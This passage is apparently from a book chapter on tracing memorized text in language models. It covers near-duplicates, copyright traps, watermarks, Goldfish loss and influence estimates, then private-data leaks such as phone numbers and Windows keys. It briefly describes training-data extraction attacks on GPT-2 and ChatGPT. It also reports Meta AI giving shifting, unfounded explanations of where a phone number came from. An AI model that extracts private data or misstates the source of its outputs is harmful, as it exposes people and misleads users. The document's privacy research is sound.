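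Near-duplicates are common in real training data. In *Mosaic Memory*, an earlier version of their 2026 paper, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences in the Pile had at least one near-duplicate with no more than four tokens replaced. For the 2026 paper they examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose creators had already removed similar documents. They took 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times and estimated that each had another 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. One source was a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes, in which little changes from one article to the next except the names and a few facts.

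The researchers chose those sequences because they were heavily repeated, so the numbers are weak evidence about a typical email. They also estimated that removing every copy that shared 50 consecutive tokens with the original would leave about 2,500 near-duplicates per sequence within 20 edits.

### Does rewording teach facts or wording?

A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text but changes many of its words. Shilov and colleagues used paraphrases of their test passages, written by three language models, as the altered copies. Each paraphrase contributed only 0.13 to 0.34 as much to memorization as an exact copy. A passage with 15 of its 100 tokens replaced at random contributed 0.43 as much, even though the random words had ruined its meaning.

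The paraphrases that contributed most also kept the most of the original wording. Those by GPT-4o shared an average of about 29 four-token runs with the original and contributed 0.34, while those by Llama 3 8B shared about 8 and contributed 0.13. With only three paraphrasing models, this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that the shared wording accounts for most of their contribution.

In the study, text with small modifications could contribute nearly as much to memorization as exact copies, but paraphrases contributed at most about a third as much. Imperial College London's press release about the study, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), is therefore misleading when it reports that text "partially modified or reworded can contribute nearly as much" as exact copies.

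A paraphrase may still teach a model the facts in a text. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FictionalQA* using invented events, so that a model could not already know the facts. They had GPT-4o write a fact sheet for each event and then several documents from it, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. In one experiment they trained models on most of the documents and held back others about the same events.

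With enough repetition, the models learned to reproduce the endings of the training documents word for word, but they reproduced almost none of the endings of the held-back documents at any point in training. Training on several articles about an event did not enable a model to recite another article about it. It did improve the models' answers to multiple-choice questions about the events, and larger models improved more.

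Another result makes it less clear that rewording teaches facts but not wording. The models also got better at questions about events that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had left out of training entirely, though by slightly less than for events included in training. The models may have picked up the general style of GPT-4o's inventions, or the stories may have overlapped more than intended. The researchers conclude that they can't cleanly separate learning the facts from learning the style.

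The fact sheets helped least with the questions, even though the models memorized them almost immediately. The set of fact sheets was much smaller, so the models went through it more times, which makes the comparison with the more varied documents somewhat unfair. Still, the result suggests that a model can recite a text and be poor at using the information in it.

If the training data contained only a tenants' advice site's summary of Ruth's email, the model might have learned that a tenant should leave a key for the engineer, but the studies give little reason to expect it to produce 60 of her exact words.

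### Translations and machine-rewritten text

The effect of rewording may depend on the size of the model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates in training. Shilov and colleagues used small pretrained models and acknowledge that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

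A translation can act like a duplicate in training without teaching a model the original wording. A French translation of Ruth's email contains almost none of her English words. A model trained only on that translation could put it back into English in many ways, so it would be very unlikely to produce the same 60 words as Ruth. A translated copy can therefore help explain why a model can reproduce a text's content, but it is a weak explanation for a long verbatim match.

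Machine-rewritten text falls between a near-duplicate and a translation. A developer might run web pages through a language model and train a new model on the results. GPT-4o's paraphrases in the mosaic experiment kept about 73 of the 100 tokens on average, which suggests how much of the original could survive, though many of these tokens were probably common words. A search for runs of 50 tokens would probably miss most such versions, even where they preserved a distinctive phrase.

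One paraphrase would be a poor source for Ruth's whole passage. Hundreds of different paraphrases might be better, because each could preserve different parts of her wording, much as Liu's garbled copies did. But Liu and colleagues did not test paraphrases, and the near-zero results for held-back documents in *FictionalQA* count against the idea. Those results are only indirect evidence, because the documents shared facts rather than a common original text.

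### What a negative search can support

A failed search for the whole of Ruth's passage is very weak evidence that the training data contains no near-copy of it. Even the usual search for runs of 50 tokens can miss a nearly perfect copy, because one changed token near the middle of the 81-token passage would leave fewer than 50 on either side. Searches for shorter runs miss fewer copies. If the investigator looks for any eight consecutive words from the passage, which is 60 words long, a copy would need at least seven changed words, spread fairly evenly, to avoid a match. Ignoring capitals and punctuation would catch still more copies.

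| Search that finds nothing | What it supports | What the data may still contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole passage | There is no identical copy in the searched data | A copy with one comma missing |
| Any run of eight words, ignoring capitals and punctuation | There is no exact or lightly edited copy | Heavily edited versions, paraphrases and translations |
| Any passage within a set number of edits | There is no near-duplicate within that tolerance | Versions just outside it, or altered copies that together preserve the wording |

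The eight-word search will often find matches for a formulaic letter, since many agents write "please do not hesitate to contact me if you" and continue in much the same way. These matches show only that the phrase is common, so a match is good evidence of memorization only if it contains an unusual detail or wording.

Searching by edit distance takes a lot of computation, so an investigator may be able to search only part of a corpus. Shilov and colleagues scanned 5% of SlimPajama, which was enough to estimate how common near-duplicates were. The same scan would miss a single copy 95% of the time, and would miss all of 20 randomly placed copies about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A negative result from a sample therefore can't rule out that the corpus contains a rare text, and Ruth's email is probably rare.

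If the search finds other agents' letters but not Ruth's own, this supports claim 3, that the training data held the text or a close variant. It weakens her allegation about the mailbox but does not refute it, because developers sometimes remove personal information before training. A version with a placeholder for the tenant's name could be Ruth's own email after cleaning.

A complete search of the training data that finds no short distinctive runs of words and no near-duplicates is much stronger evidence against claim 3. If the draft still contains 60 consecutive words of hers with unusual details, the records are most likely incomplete. The investigator should ask whether the search covered every stage of training, including later fine-tuning, and check the logs again for signs of a pasted thread or a search result that nobody saved.

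## Identifying which copy the model learned from

Suppose the search of the training data finds Ruth's passage in the housing forum post, on the advice site that quoted the post, and on a dozen sites that copied the advice page. This establishes claim 3, that the training data held the text or a close variant. It leaves claim 4 open, because the developer may also have trained on her mailbox through a source the search didn't cover.

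Whether Ruth needs claim 4 depends on her complaint. If she objects that the chatbot sends her words to strangers, the page the model learned them from hardly matters. But if she alleges that somebody took her private mail, the source matters, because reproducing a passage learned from the forum is not evidence of that.

Copyright claims also differ in whether they depend on which copy the model learned from. A novelist doesn't need to know which copy a model trained on to complain that it outputs her book, but if she alleges that the developer downloaded a pirated file, she needs evidence about that file. A programmer who alleges that a developer removed the licence from his code has to consider that someone else may have removed it first. Download records are better evidence for such claims than a model's output, though outsiders seldom see them before a lawsuit.

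### Misprints, editions and invented entries

Copies of a text often differ in small ways, and an output that shares an oddity with only one of them probably derives from that one. Courts have long used the same reasoning in copyright cases, because two people working independently may both get a fact right but are unlikely to make the same mistake.

Some publishers plant mistakes in their work. Rural, an American telephone company, put a few fictitious listings in its directory, and four of them appeared in a rival directory published by Feist, which was excellent evidence of copying. Feist still won in the Supreme Court in 1991 because copyright didn't protect the names and numbers it had taken.

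Some textual variants narrow down the source more than others. In the British edition of the first *Harry Potter* book, Sellotape holds Harry's glasses together, and in the American edition, Scotch tape does. A model that writes "Scotch tape" in that passage probably learned from the American text, but it could have done so from any of thousands of files. A scanning error such as "modem" for "modern" can narrow the source further, because it might occur in only one scan and the copies made from it.

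A missing error is much weaker evidence. A model may correct a misspelling because the rest of its training data has the right spelling, and developers clean their data, which can remove errors before training. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a report on two open Swiss models, describes discarding poor scans from a collection of old books and removing page numbers and tables of contents.

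### Comparing two copies of Ruth's email

The 60 words in the draft are the same in Ruth's email and in the forum post, so they can't separate the two. But say that the draft goes on for a few more lines, which also follow the email closely, and that the tenant retyped those lines with three changes. The investigator can ask how probable each reading in the draft would be if the model had learned the text from the email alone, and how probable if it had learned it from the forum alone. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a likelihood ratio. The probabilities here are invented:

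| Ruth's email | Forum post | Draft | Probability if learned from the email | Probability if learned from the forum | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| flow valve | flue valve | flue valve | 0.05 | 0.90 | 18 |
| stopcock | stop cok | stopcock | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| cold weekend | cold week | cold week | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 |

If the readings are independent once the source is fixed, the ratios multiply:

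odds of forum to email = prior odds × 18 × 0.42 × 8 ≈ prior odds × 61

An investigator who initially considered the forum and the mailbox equally likely sources would now put the probability of the forum at about 98%. One who initially considered the mailbox ten times as likely, perhaps because the chatbot's supplier also hosts the agency's mail, would now favor the forum by about 6 to 1.

The correct spelling of "stopcock" in the draft is very weak evidence against the forum as the model's source. If the draft had said "stop cok", that misspelling might have favored the forum by several hundred to one, since a model that had learned only from the email would almost never write it.

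The 0.05 is the most doubtful number, because a flue is part of a boiler and a model might write "flue valve" unprompted. The investigator could check it by giving the preceding words to a model whose training ended before Ruth wrote the email and measuring the probability of "flue". If that probability were 0.3, the first ratio would drop from 18 to 3 and the total from 61 to about 10.

### When the variants spread

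The calculation compared only two copies. Suppose the advice site corrected the spelling when it quoted the post. Its page would then have "flue valve", "stopcock" and "cold week", the same three readings as the draft, and would fit better than either of those two copies. The dozen sites that copied the page have the same readings, so the ratio between any two of these thirteen pages is 1. If all fifteen copies start out equally likely to be the source, each of the thirteen ends up with a probability of about 7%, the forum post with 3%, and Ruth's email with 0.05%. The readings are still strong evidence against her email, but they can't show which page was the source.

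Readings can also spread into the mailbox. If the tenant later sent Ruth a complaint with the forum text pasted at the bottom, her mailbox would hold both versions, and the readings would not help distinguish the mailbox from the forum as the model's source.

A planted error no longer identifies which copy a model learned from once other sources repeat it. The *New Oxford American Dictionary* included an invented word, "esquivalience", in 2001. Journalists wrote about it a few years later, so a model could now learn the word from articles without training on the dictionary.

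A model can also introduce differences. Cooper and Grimmelmann print a passage generated by GPT-4 beside the matching text from a *New York Times* investigation of taxi medallions. GPT-4 wrote "key initiatives" where the article has "priorities", and left out two passages that mention Mayor de Blasio, along with the "But" that opened the next paragraph. A shorter version of the article on another site would explain these differences well, but so would imperfect memorization, since a model that skipped the passages would be unlikely to write "But". Finding a copy with the same omissions and "key initiatives" would be strong evidence that GPT-4 learned from that copy. Without one, we can't tell from the differences which site GPT-4's training text came from.

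### Planting text before training

Anyone can look for accidental variants after a model is trained, but planted text has to be in place before the developer collects the training data. So nothing Ruth adds to her emails today can help trace the source of the chatbot's existing draft.

In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) adapted the mapmaker's fictitious street to language models. They generated nonsense passages of 25, 50 or 100 tokens and inserted each one between 1 and 1,000 times into a single public-domain book. A partner team then trained CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on 3 trillion tokens that included the books. Two existing methods for detecting whether a whole book was in the training data scored 0.51 and 0.52 on books without traps, where guessing scores 0.5.

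The traps did better, but only when they were long and repeated many times. In the best of three tests, a 100-token trap repeated 1,000 times scored 0.75, while a 50-token trap repeated 100 times scored 0.52. Fame and style can't explain the result, because Meeus and colleagues assigned the traps at random and compared them with similar passages they had held back. Odd wording also helped among the longest and most repeated traps, where the score rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable text to 0.8 for the least predictable.

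Repeating a 100-token trap a thousand times adds 100,000 tokens to an author's text, slightly more than the length of the average book in the experiment. Meeus and colleagues suggest that online publishers could hide traps in parts of a web page that readers don't see, and they confirmed that a standard crawler collected one. But a developer who removes repeated passages would delete most of the copies, so Shilov and colleagues proposed planting slightly different versions of the same trap.

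A score of 0.75 is also a poor basis for accusing anyone. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) notes that Meeus and colleagues did not bound the false positive rate, and it describes a test that does. An author draws one string at random from, say, 1,000 equally suitable ones, publishes it, and keeps the other 999 private. After training, the author ranks all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns them. If the model never trained on the published string, that string is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten.

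Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, provided a similar guarantee for marks that an author spreads over many documents. The marks are either random strings or lookalike characters that replace ordinary letters. They also studied BLOOM-176B, an open model whose training data already contained cryptographic hashes, which look random. They could reliably detect the hashes that occurred at least 90 times in that data.

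Later methods put the mark in the choice of words, which makes it harder to see and remove. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), an author rewords each document several ways, statistically biasing each version toward a different secret set of words, and publishes only one version. If the model consistently assigns higher probability to the published versions than to the private ones, it probably trained on them. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) needs only a model's outputs and can tell several datasets apart if each has its own secret key. It works less well when answers are short or leave little choice of words. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) also works from outputs and guarantees a false-positive rate. The last two papers studied fine-tuning, where marked text is usually a much larger share of the data than in the original training run.

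Ruth would have needed different reference numbers in the stored and sent copies of her email to tell whether the model learned it from the mailbox or the forum. A single number in the footer would have gone to the forum with the rest of the text. Even with different numbers, the one in the sent copy could still have spread from site to site, as the BIG-bench marker did.

### Texts that Apertus trained on but could not recite

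A model may show no verbatim recall of a planted text. The developers of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Apertus models inserted thousands of passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, into the training data between 1 and 128 times each. They then gave the models the start of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the real text.

The main score was the length of the longest series of tokens that occurs in the same order in both the generated and real texts, allowing gaps, divided by the length of the real text. Unrelated English texts score well above zero because they share common words. With the larger model and greedy decoding, passages that were never in the training data scored 0.178, and passages that appeared in it 128 times scored 0.188. As with *Sandman Slim*, a failed completion test did not mean that the text was missing from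 the training data.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute the result to the Goldfish loss, a change to what the model learns from each passage. In ordinary training, every token counts toward the loss that training reduces. The Goldfish loss skips some of them:

loss = −(1/m) × [g₁ log P(y₁) + g₂ log P(y₂ | y₁) + … + gₙ log P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Here g is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and m is the number of tokens not skipped. The program decides whether to skip a token by hashing the 50 tokens before it, so an exact copy of a passage has the same tokens skipped every time. If the choice were random on each pass, the model would soon be trained to predict every token in a repeated passage. A skipped token is still part of the input when the model predicts later ones, but the model is never trained to produce it at that point. When the model generates the passage, it may therefore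 get that token wrong, and one wrong token can make the rest diverge from the original.

Apertus's training loss skipped about 0.3 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens, or 2%. A 500-token continuation would include about ten skipped tokens. If the model guessed each one correctly half the time, it would guess all ten correctly about once in a thousand attempts. Ruth's 81 tokens would include one or two skipped tokens, and about one in five passages of that length would include none, so skipping tokens protects a short email less reliably than a chapter.

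The tests compare trained and untrained passages within the same models, so they don't show how much of the result is due to the loss function. CroissantLLM was trained with an ordinary loss, and traps repeated 100 times were still hard to detect in it, though it is a far smaller model. The repeated passages did have some effect on Apertus. Its greedy continuations tend to loop, but those for passages it was trained on 128 times contained about 44 more distinct tokens per 500 than those for untrained passages.

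The exceptions were 22 of 10,672 passages that scored at least 0.7, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible. These works also appear many times on the web, often with different line breaks. A different line break changes the preceding 50 tokens and therefore which tokens are skipped, so the model can learn from a web page a token that it skipped in the Gutenberg copy. Even developers who plant a text and count its copies can't assume that a recitation came from those copies.

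### Tracing with access to the training data

With the training data or the model's weights, an investigator can trace a passage in three ways, at very different costs.

Of the available methods, exact-match search needs the least computation. The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit behind the OLMo models, released OLMoTrace in 2025. It finds long stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data, favours those with rarer words, and displays the documents that contain them. A search takes seconds but requires a prebuilt index, which takes up tens of terabytes for several trillion tokens. OLMoTrace can show candidate documents and their differences in wording, but a match doesn't establish that the model learned the words from that document.

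Influence estimates try to measure what each document contributed. They approximate how much less probable an output would become if the developer had left one document out:

increase in loss on the output ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

N is the number of training documents. The gradient ∇L(document) describes how the loss on that document changes as the weights change, and ∇L(output) does the same for the output. When the two are similar, training on the document made the output more likely. H is the curvature of the training loss around the final weights. It is far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document they score. Computing these for a whole corpus takes about as much computation as another pass of training, so they usually score only a shortlist. The result estimates the effect of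 a small change to a finished model, which can differ from the effect of retraining.

Retraining without the document is the most direct test, but it requires by far the most computation. Training CroissantLLM, a tiny model by current standards, took 17 days on 240 graphics processors, or about 98,000 processor-hours. Leaving out each of the fourteen public copies of Ruth's email in turn would take fourteen such runs, or around 1.4 million processor-hours. Training also involves chance, so confirming a small difference between two models would take several runs of each.

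Retraining the model without one copy at a time might not show which copy it learned from. Suppose the model produces Ruth's passage 95% of the time when trained on all fourteen copies, 94% when trained on any thirteen, and never when trained on none. Removing any single copy then makes almost no difference, as with repeated emails in a prompt, although the copies together account for the whole effect. Influence estimates have the same weakness because they approximate the effect of removing a copy.

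It makes more sense to remove copies in groups, including near-duplicates. Near-duplicates were enough for Liu and colleagues' retrained models to complete many deleted passages. For Ruth, one model would train without her mailbox and another without the public copies. If only the second failed to produce the passage, the public copies were the source that mattered. If both still produced it, either source was enough, and it would be misleading to say that the original model learned the passage from only one of them.

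### Tim Davis and GitHub Copilot

In October 2022, Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, complained on Twitter that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, was producing large chunks of his copyrighted code without attribution or a licence. DevClass reported that he had typed the comment "sparse matrix transpose" and that Copilot's top suggestion closely matched a function he had written, including his comments. Alex Graveley, who invented Copilot, replied that the code was "Similar, but different". Slashdot's *How GitHub Copilot Could Steer Microsoft Into a Copyright Storm* describes Copilot's copying as "verbatim, or nearly so".

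Copilot can draw on files open in the programmer's editor, so Davis's own files were an obvious confound. Another developer got similar results, which makes that explanation unlikely. Davis also said he had turned on the setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. The suggestion may have differed enough to pass the filter, as Graveley's reply would imply, or the filter may have missed it.

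It is still unclear which copy the model learned from. The file header in Davis's *cs_transpose.c* has his copyright notice and names the LGPL, a licence that lets others reuse the code on certain conditions. Other projects had copied the function, and at least one had left out those terms. Davis submitted a correction to that project, explaining that its headers wrongly implied a more permissive BSD licence and wrongly credited the project's own authors. GitHub (2021) had earlier reasoned that because its model is trained on each file only once, a snippet it recites must exist in many files. That is plausible for most recitations, though models occasionally memorize text that occurs only once.

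If Copilot's model learned the function from mislabelled copies, someone else had removed Davis's licence before GitHub used the code. This would matter to a claim that GitHub removed the licence, but not to a claim that Copilot can output his work. Davis's correction proves that one such copy existed, but it doesn't prove that the model trained on it.

The missing licence in Copilot's suggestion doesn't help identify which copy the model learned from. The licence is at the top of the file and the suggestion was for a function further down, so a model trained on a properly labelled copy would probably have left it out too. The small differences that Graveley mentioned would be more useful, if an investigator compared them line by line with every public copy. That comparison needs Copilot's raw output, because published quotations may contain changes that Copilot didn't make. DevClass prints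 one of the matching comments with "A(I,j)", where Davis's code has "A(i,j)", and the capital letter could easily be a word processor's correction.

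## Leaks of private information

A language model can output private information without having memorized it. If a chatbot puts someone's mobile number in a letter to a stranger, memorization seems the obvious explanation, because the number occurs in few documents and a model is unlikely to guess eleven particular digits. But the number may have been in the prompt, or the chatbot may have fetched it from the web, since details that people consider private are sometimes on public pages. Some private details also follow a pattern that a model can guess, and a number that the model made up may happen to be somebody's.

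People disagree about what counts as private. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave out a writer's former contact details, and points out that every home in American cities once received a phone book listing such details. Tech Times' *AI Chatbots Can Leak Your Personal Contact Including Phone Numbers, Sensitive Data* (2026), which seems to describe the same test, traces the details to an old public government document. ChatGPT could have obtained that document through training or through a search, so finding it doesn't show which.

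### Contact details from GPT-2

In a 2021 study, Carlini and colleagues soundly attributed text produced by OpenAI's GPT-2 to memorization. They generated 600,000 samples and picked out 1,800 to which the model assigned unusually high probability, for example compared with a smaller model. They then searched for the text on the web, and OpenAI checked their findings against the training data. Of the 1,800 samples, 604 contained memorized text, and 32 of those included contact information, half of it for private individuals. In one case GPT-2 produced a person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and postal address, all of them correct.

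The other explanations are weak here. GPT-2 had no search tool, and the prompts were either empty or a few words of web text. Comparing the model's probabilities with other estimates removed much of the predictable text, and OpenAI confirmed that the rest was in the training data, which is help that few investigators get from a developer.

Researchers without access to a model's training data have to find a substitute for it. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in fees. They confirmed the passages by matching runs of at least 50 tokens to text in a collection of roughly ten terabytes of public web data they had assembled. About 17% of the outputs they examined for personal details contained memorized ones. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal details, about six in seven contained real ones.

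The attack shows that a commercial chatbot can hold personal details in its weights even if it rarely produces them. These figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would see a stranger's details. Xiong and colleagues note that the attack produced up to 150 times more training text than typical queries.

### When an invented number belongs to someone

British mobile numbers have eleven digits. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a company's number, and the model gets the first five digits right and makes up the other six. There are 10⁶, or a million, ways to complete the number. If phone companies have assigned 400,000 of them to customers, then

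P(the number belongs to someone | the model invented it) = 400,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.4

If a chatbot gives out a phone number and a stranger answers it, that is very weak evidence that the model memorized anything. This is true even if the chance of reaching that particular stranger was one in a million, because nobody had named him before the chatbot answered. Whoever owned the number would have complained, and if nobody had owned it, there would have been no complaint.

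The one-in-a-million figure applies when the user names the person first. If someone asks for Ruth's number and the model gives it correctly, with no copy in the context and no search, the model is very unlikely to have made it up.

When nobody named the owner in advance, other facts can help to separate invention from memory:

- Whether the number was on the public web before the training cutoff. Suppose 2% of the assigned numbers in the range were. An invented number that reaches somebody then has a 2% chance of being one of them, whereas a number that the model learned from the web certainly is. Finding an old public listing therefore favors memory over invention by 50 to 1. It is no help in ruling out a search, which would also need a listing.
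- Whether the number comes back in new sessions with search off. If every completion were equally likely, two inventions would agree once in a million attempts. Models don't invent digits evenly, though, and may return to an easy sequence such as 123456.
- What comes with the number. A model that also gives the owner's name or employer has probably seen them together.
- How probable the model finds it. An investigator with access to the probabilities can compare the number with others from the same range that have never been online.

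### The WhatsApp assistant

The Guardian reported a similar case on 18 June 2025. Barry Smethurst was waiting for a late train to Manchester when he asked WhatsApp's assistant, Meta AI, for the train company's contact number. It gave him the mobile number of James Gray, a property executive in Oxfordshire with no connection to the railway. The OECD's incident monitor lists the case under the title *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). The word "Leaks" implies that the system held the number, which is disputed.

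When Smethurst pressed the assistant, it first suggested that the number might have come from a database, then said that it had generated digits in the format of a British mobile number. Neither answer is good evidence of where the number came from, because a model cannot reliably report the source of its words.

Meta supplied two better clues when it said that Gray's number was publicly available and had the same first five digits as the train company's customer service number. Meta also said that it did not train Meta AI on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp or on their private conversations.

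The shared digits suggest that the model started on the right number and went wrong partway through. British mobile numbers have hundreds of possible five-digit beginnings, so if the model had recalled an unrelated number, the first five digits would be unlikely to match. A search also seems a poor explanation, since a query about trains would probably not return a page about a property executive.

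After those five digits, the model could have invented the other six or completed a memorized number that starts the same way. The number's public listing is evidence of memorization, but how strong depends on what share of numbers in the range are on the web, which nobody has published. If the share is a hypothetical 2%, the listing is 50 times as likely under memorization as under invention, but at 20% it is only 5 times as likely. An investigator who already thought invention was much more common than memorization could reasonably still favor invention. Repeating Smethurst's request many times with search off, before Meta changed the model, would have been much more informative than either of Meta's clues.

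### Numbers that keep coming back

*El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes Fernando, a Spanish engineer who received at least eight messages or calls meant for businesses between August and October. A woman wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, another had a question for a clinic about laser treatment, and other people were trying to reach a bicycle shop and a car wash. When Fernando could find out where they had got his number, it was usually from Google's Gemini Flash. In one case, ChatGPT had given it to a Russian cook looking for work at a restaurant.

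Chance can't explain this if the models are equally likely to invent any possible number. Spain has more than 100 million possible mobile numbers. Even if Gemini made up a million of them over those months and somebody contacted every one, Fernando would get 0.01 contacts on average. The chance that anyone in Spain would get eight is less than one in a trillion.

That leaves several explanations. His number might be on a page that both companies trained on or that both chatbots found in a search. Web designers might have used it as a dummy number in a template, which would explain why so many unrelated businesses appeared to have it. Or the digits might form a sequence that models tend to produce, so both could have generated it without learning it from any page. A sensible first test would be to search the web for the number, and a second would be to ask the chatbots for the phone numbers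 of invented businesses. If Gemini gave Fernando's number for those too, no listing for a particular pharmacy or clinic could be responsible.

If a model's answer to the same question changes, that suggests the model is inventing it. *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, the Slovenian version of Guo's MIT Technology Review report from May 2026, describes a stranger who contacted Daniel Abraham, an Israeli software engineer, for help with the payment app PayBox. Gemini had given out Abraham's private number as PayBox's WhatsApp support line, which does not exist. When Abraham asked Gemini, it gave him someone else's number, and when Guo asked, it gave her the number of a credit card company that works with PayBox.

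If the model had memorized a link between PayBox and Abraham's number, the number should have come up more than once. The model could still have memorized it from somewhere else and used it to fill a gap. The experts Guo consulted think personal data in the training material is the most likely cause of such cases, though she adds that the exact mechanism is hard to establish. In Abraham's case, the model gave three different numbers in three answers, which is at least as good evidence of guessing as of memorization.

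Rob Price's case looks much more like memorization. Price, a Business Insider reporter who covers Silicon Valley, found himself in a WhatsApp group of strangers who had saved his number as "Meta AI". According to Futurism, a screenshot showed the chatbot giving out the number as its own. Price had published the number himself in roughly 300 stories. A model trained on many of them could easily have learned to follow a mention of a technology company with his contact details, though the chatbot could also have found the stories through a search.

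### How much the prompt gives away

When a test asks a model to complete text containing personal details, the prompt can contain most of the answer. For example, a web page might list a firm's fax number as 01632 960158 and, on the next line, its phone number as 01632 960151. If the prompt includes the fax number, the model can copy the first ten of the phone number's eleven digits and only has to guess the last.

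Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of the apparent leakage comes from such cues. They used three models with 0.56, 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, all trained on a public multilingual collection of web pages called mC4. From its pages in 32 languages they collected about 49,000 combinations of a name, an email address and a phone number. They defined the cue in a prompt as

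cue = length of the longest run of characters shared by prompt and target / length of target

after removing punctuation and, for phone numbers, everything but the digits. For email addresses, they averaged the scores of the parts before and after the @ sign, giving the longer part more weight. In the fax example the cue is 10/11, or 0.91.

They first ran completion tests, giving each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number. The largest model recovered 527 email addresses, or 1.08%, and 118 phone numbers, or 0.23%. Most of the successes had strong cues:

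| Target | Average cue when the model succeeded | Average cue when it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email address | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone number | 0.85 | 0.18 |

When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with a cue below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero. Half of the recovered phone numbers came from French pages, which contained many nearly identical numbers.

The next test gave the model only a name, or a name and one other detail, and asked for a missing detail. Across six wordings of the prompt, the largest model gave the correct email address 172 times, or in 0.06% of attempts. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, usually built from the owner's name. The 12 correct phone numbers were all Russian, and each time the prompt included an email address that contained the phone number's digits.

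A high cue doesn't prove that the model guessed, because it could have memorized a number that was also easy to guess. A comparison with 16,826 examples from outside the training data is better evidence. At each level of cue, the models recovered details from these examples about as often as from the training examples. If training had added much, they should have recovered more from the training examples.

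Luo and colleagues conclude that cues explain previously reported leaks better than memorization does, which is a little too strong. They write that successes with phone numbers occurred only with strong cues, but their results include an English number with a cue of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33. The largest model also recovered a Belarusian email address with a cue of zero. A model is unlikely to guess most of a phone number, so these few cases are the best candidates for real memorization. The average result can't rule them out, and even a single leak matters to the person whose number it is. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, where they write that cues may inflate estimates.

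The models are also small and old by current standards, and larger models usually memorize more. The study did not test personal details that enter a model during fine-tuning, for which a company might well use its own correspondence.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the models for lists of phone numbers without naming anyone. The largest model produced 2,074 numbers that they counted as real, which was 0.28% of its output and implies about 740,000 numbers in total. They treat this share as negligible. But as with the invented mobile number, they don't report how many would have matched by chance. If 0.28% of all plausible numbers in those countries are in mC4, a model that memorized nothing would produce matches at the same rate. Checking the same output against numbers that appear only outside mC4 would help estimate the chance rate.

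Work email addresses are especially easy to guess because most employers use one pattern. In December 2023, The New York Times reported that researchers had got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to output contact details for more than 30 Times employees. About 80% of the work addresses were correct, but many personal addresses were slightly or entirely wrong. One would expect this from a model that had learned the newspaper's address pattern, even if it had not memorized any employee's address. A fairer test would use people who joined the newspaper after the training cutoff. If the model also got 80% of their work addresses right, the original result would not be evidence of memorization.

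### Amazon's warning

Business Insider reported in January 2023 that an Amazon lawyer had told employees not to give ChatGPT confidential information, because OpenAI might use it as training data. The lawyer added that there had already been instances of ChatGPT output that "closely matches existing material". Many readers took this to mean that ChatGPT had learned company secrets from Amazon employees.

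The dates make it very unlikely that ChatGPT had memorized what employees typed into it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two months before, and said at the time that the underlying model had finished training early that year. That training could not have included anything employees typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the chatbot in the following weeks, so it could have learned the text through later fine-tuning. But OpenAI would have had to collect the conversations and train on them within weeks, and the model would have had to memorize text that probably occurred only once or twice.

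The lawyer's remark may still have been accurate, but the report doesn't include the outputs or the internal material, so other explanations can't be ruled out. The two may have been similar because both used a standard solution to a common programming problem. The material might also have been on a public site before training, or an employee might have pasted part of it into the prompt. The warning was sensible advice about future models, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT had memorized Amazon's confidential text.

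### Windows keys

Windows product keys are much harder to guess than phone numbers. A modern key has 25 characters, each one of 24 possible letters and digits, so there are about 3 × 10³⁴ combinations. If a model with no search tool produces an existing key that wasn't in the prompt, it has almost certainly memorized the key.

In June 2023, users posted Windows keys that ChatGPT had given them. Technology sites reported that these were generic keys, which let someone install Windows but not activate it. Microsoft publishes such keys in its documentation, and many websites repeat them. So ChatGPT had probably memorized the keys, but they weren't secret.

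Marco Figueroa, who runs a bug bounty programme for AI systems at Mozilla, reported a similar result in July 2025. He described the keys as commonly seen on public forums. The Register added that at least one belonged to the bank Wells Fargo. A company key on a public forum is still a security problem, and a chatbot that repeats it may make the problem worse. But the key's appearance in an answer doesn't show that OpenAI had access to the bank's systems.

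A model can generate a valid key without having memorized it. Windows 95 keys had a much simpler format, and in April 2023 a YouTuber found that about one in 30 of those ChatGPT generated was valid. As with phone numbers, validity is good evidence of memorization only when valid examples are rare.

### Choosing a remedy

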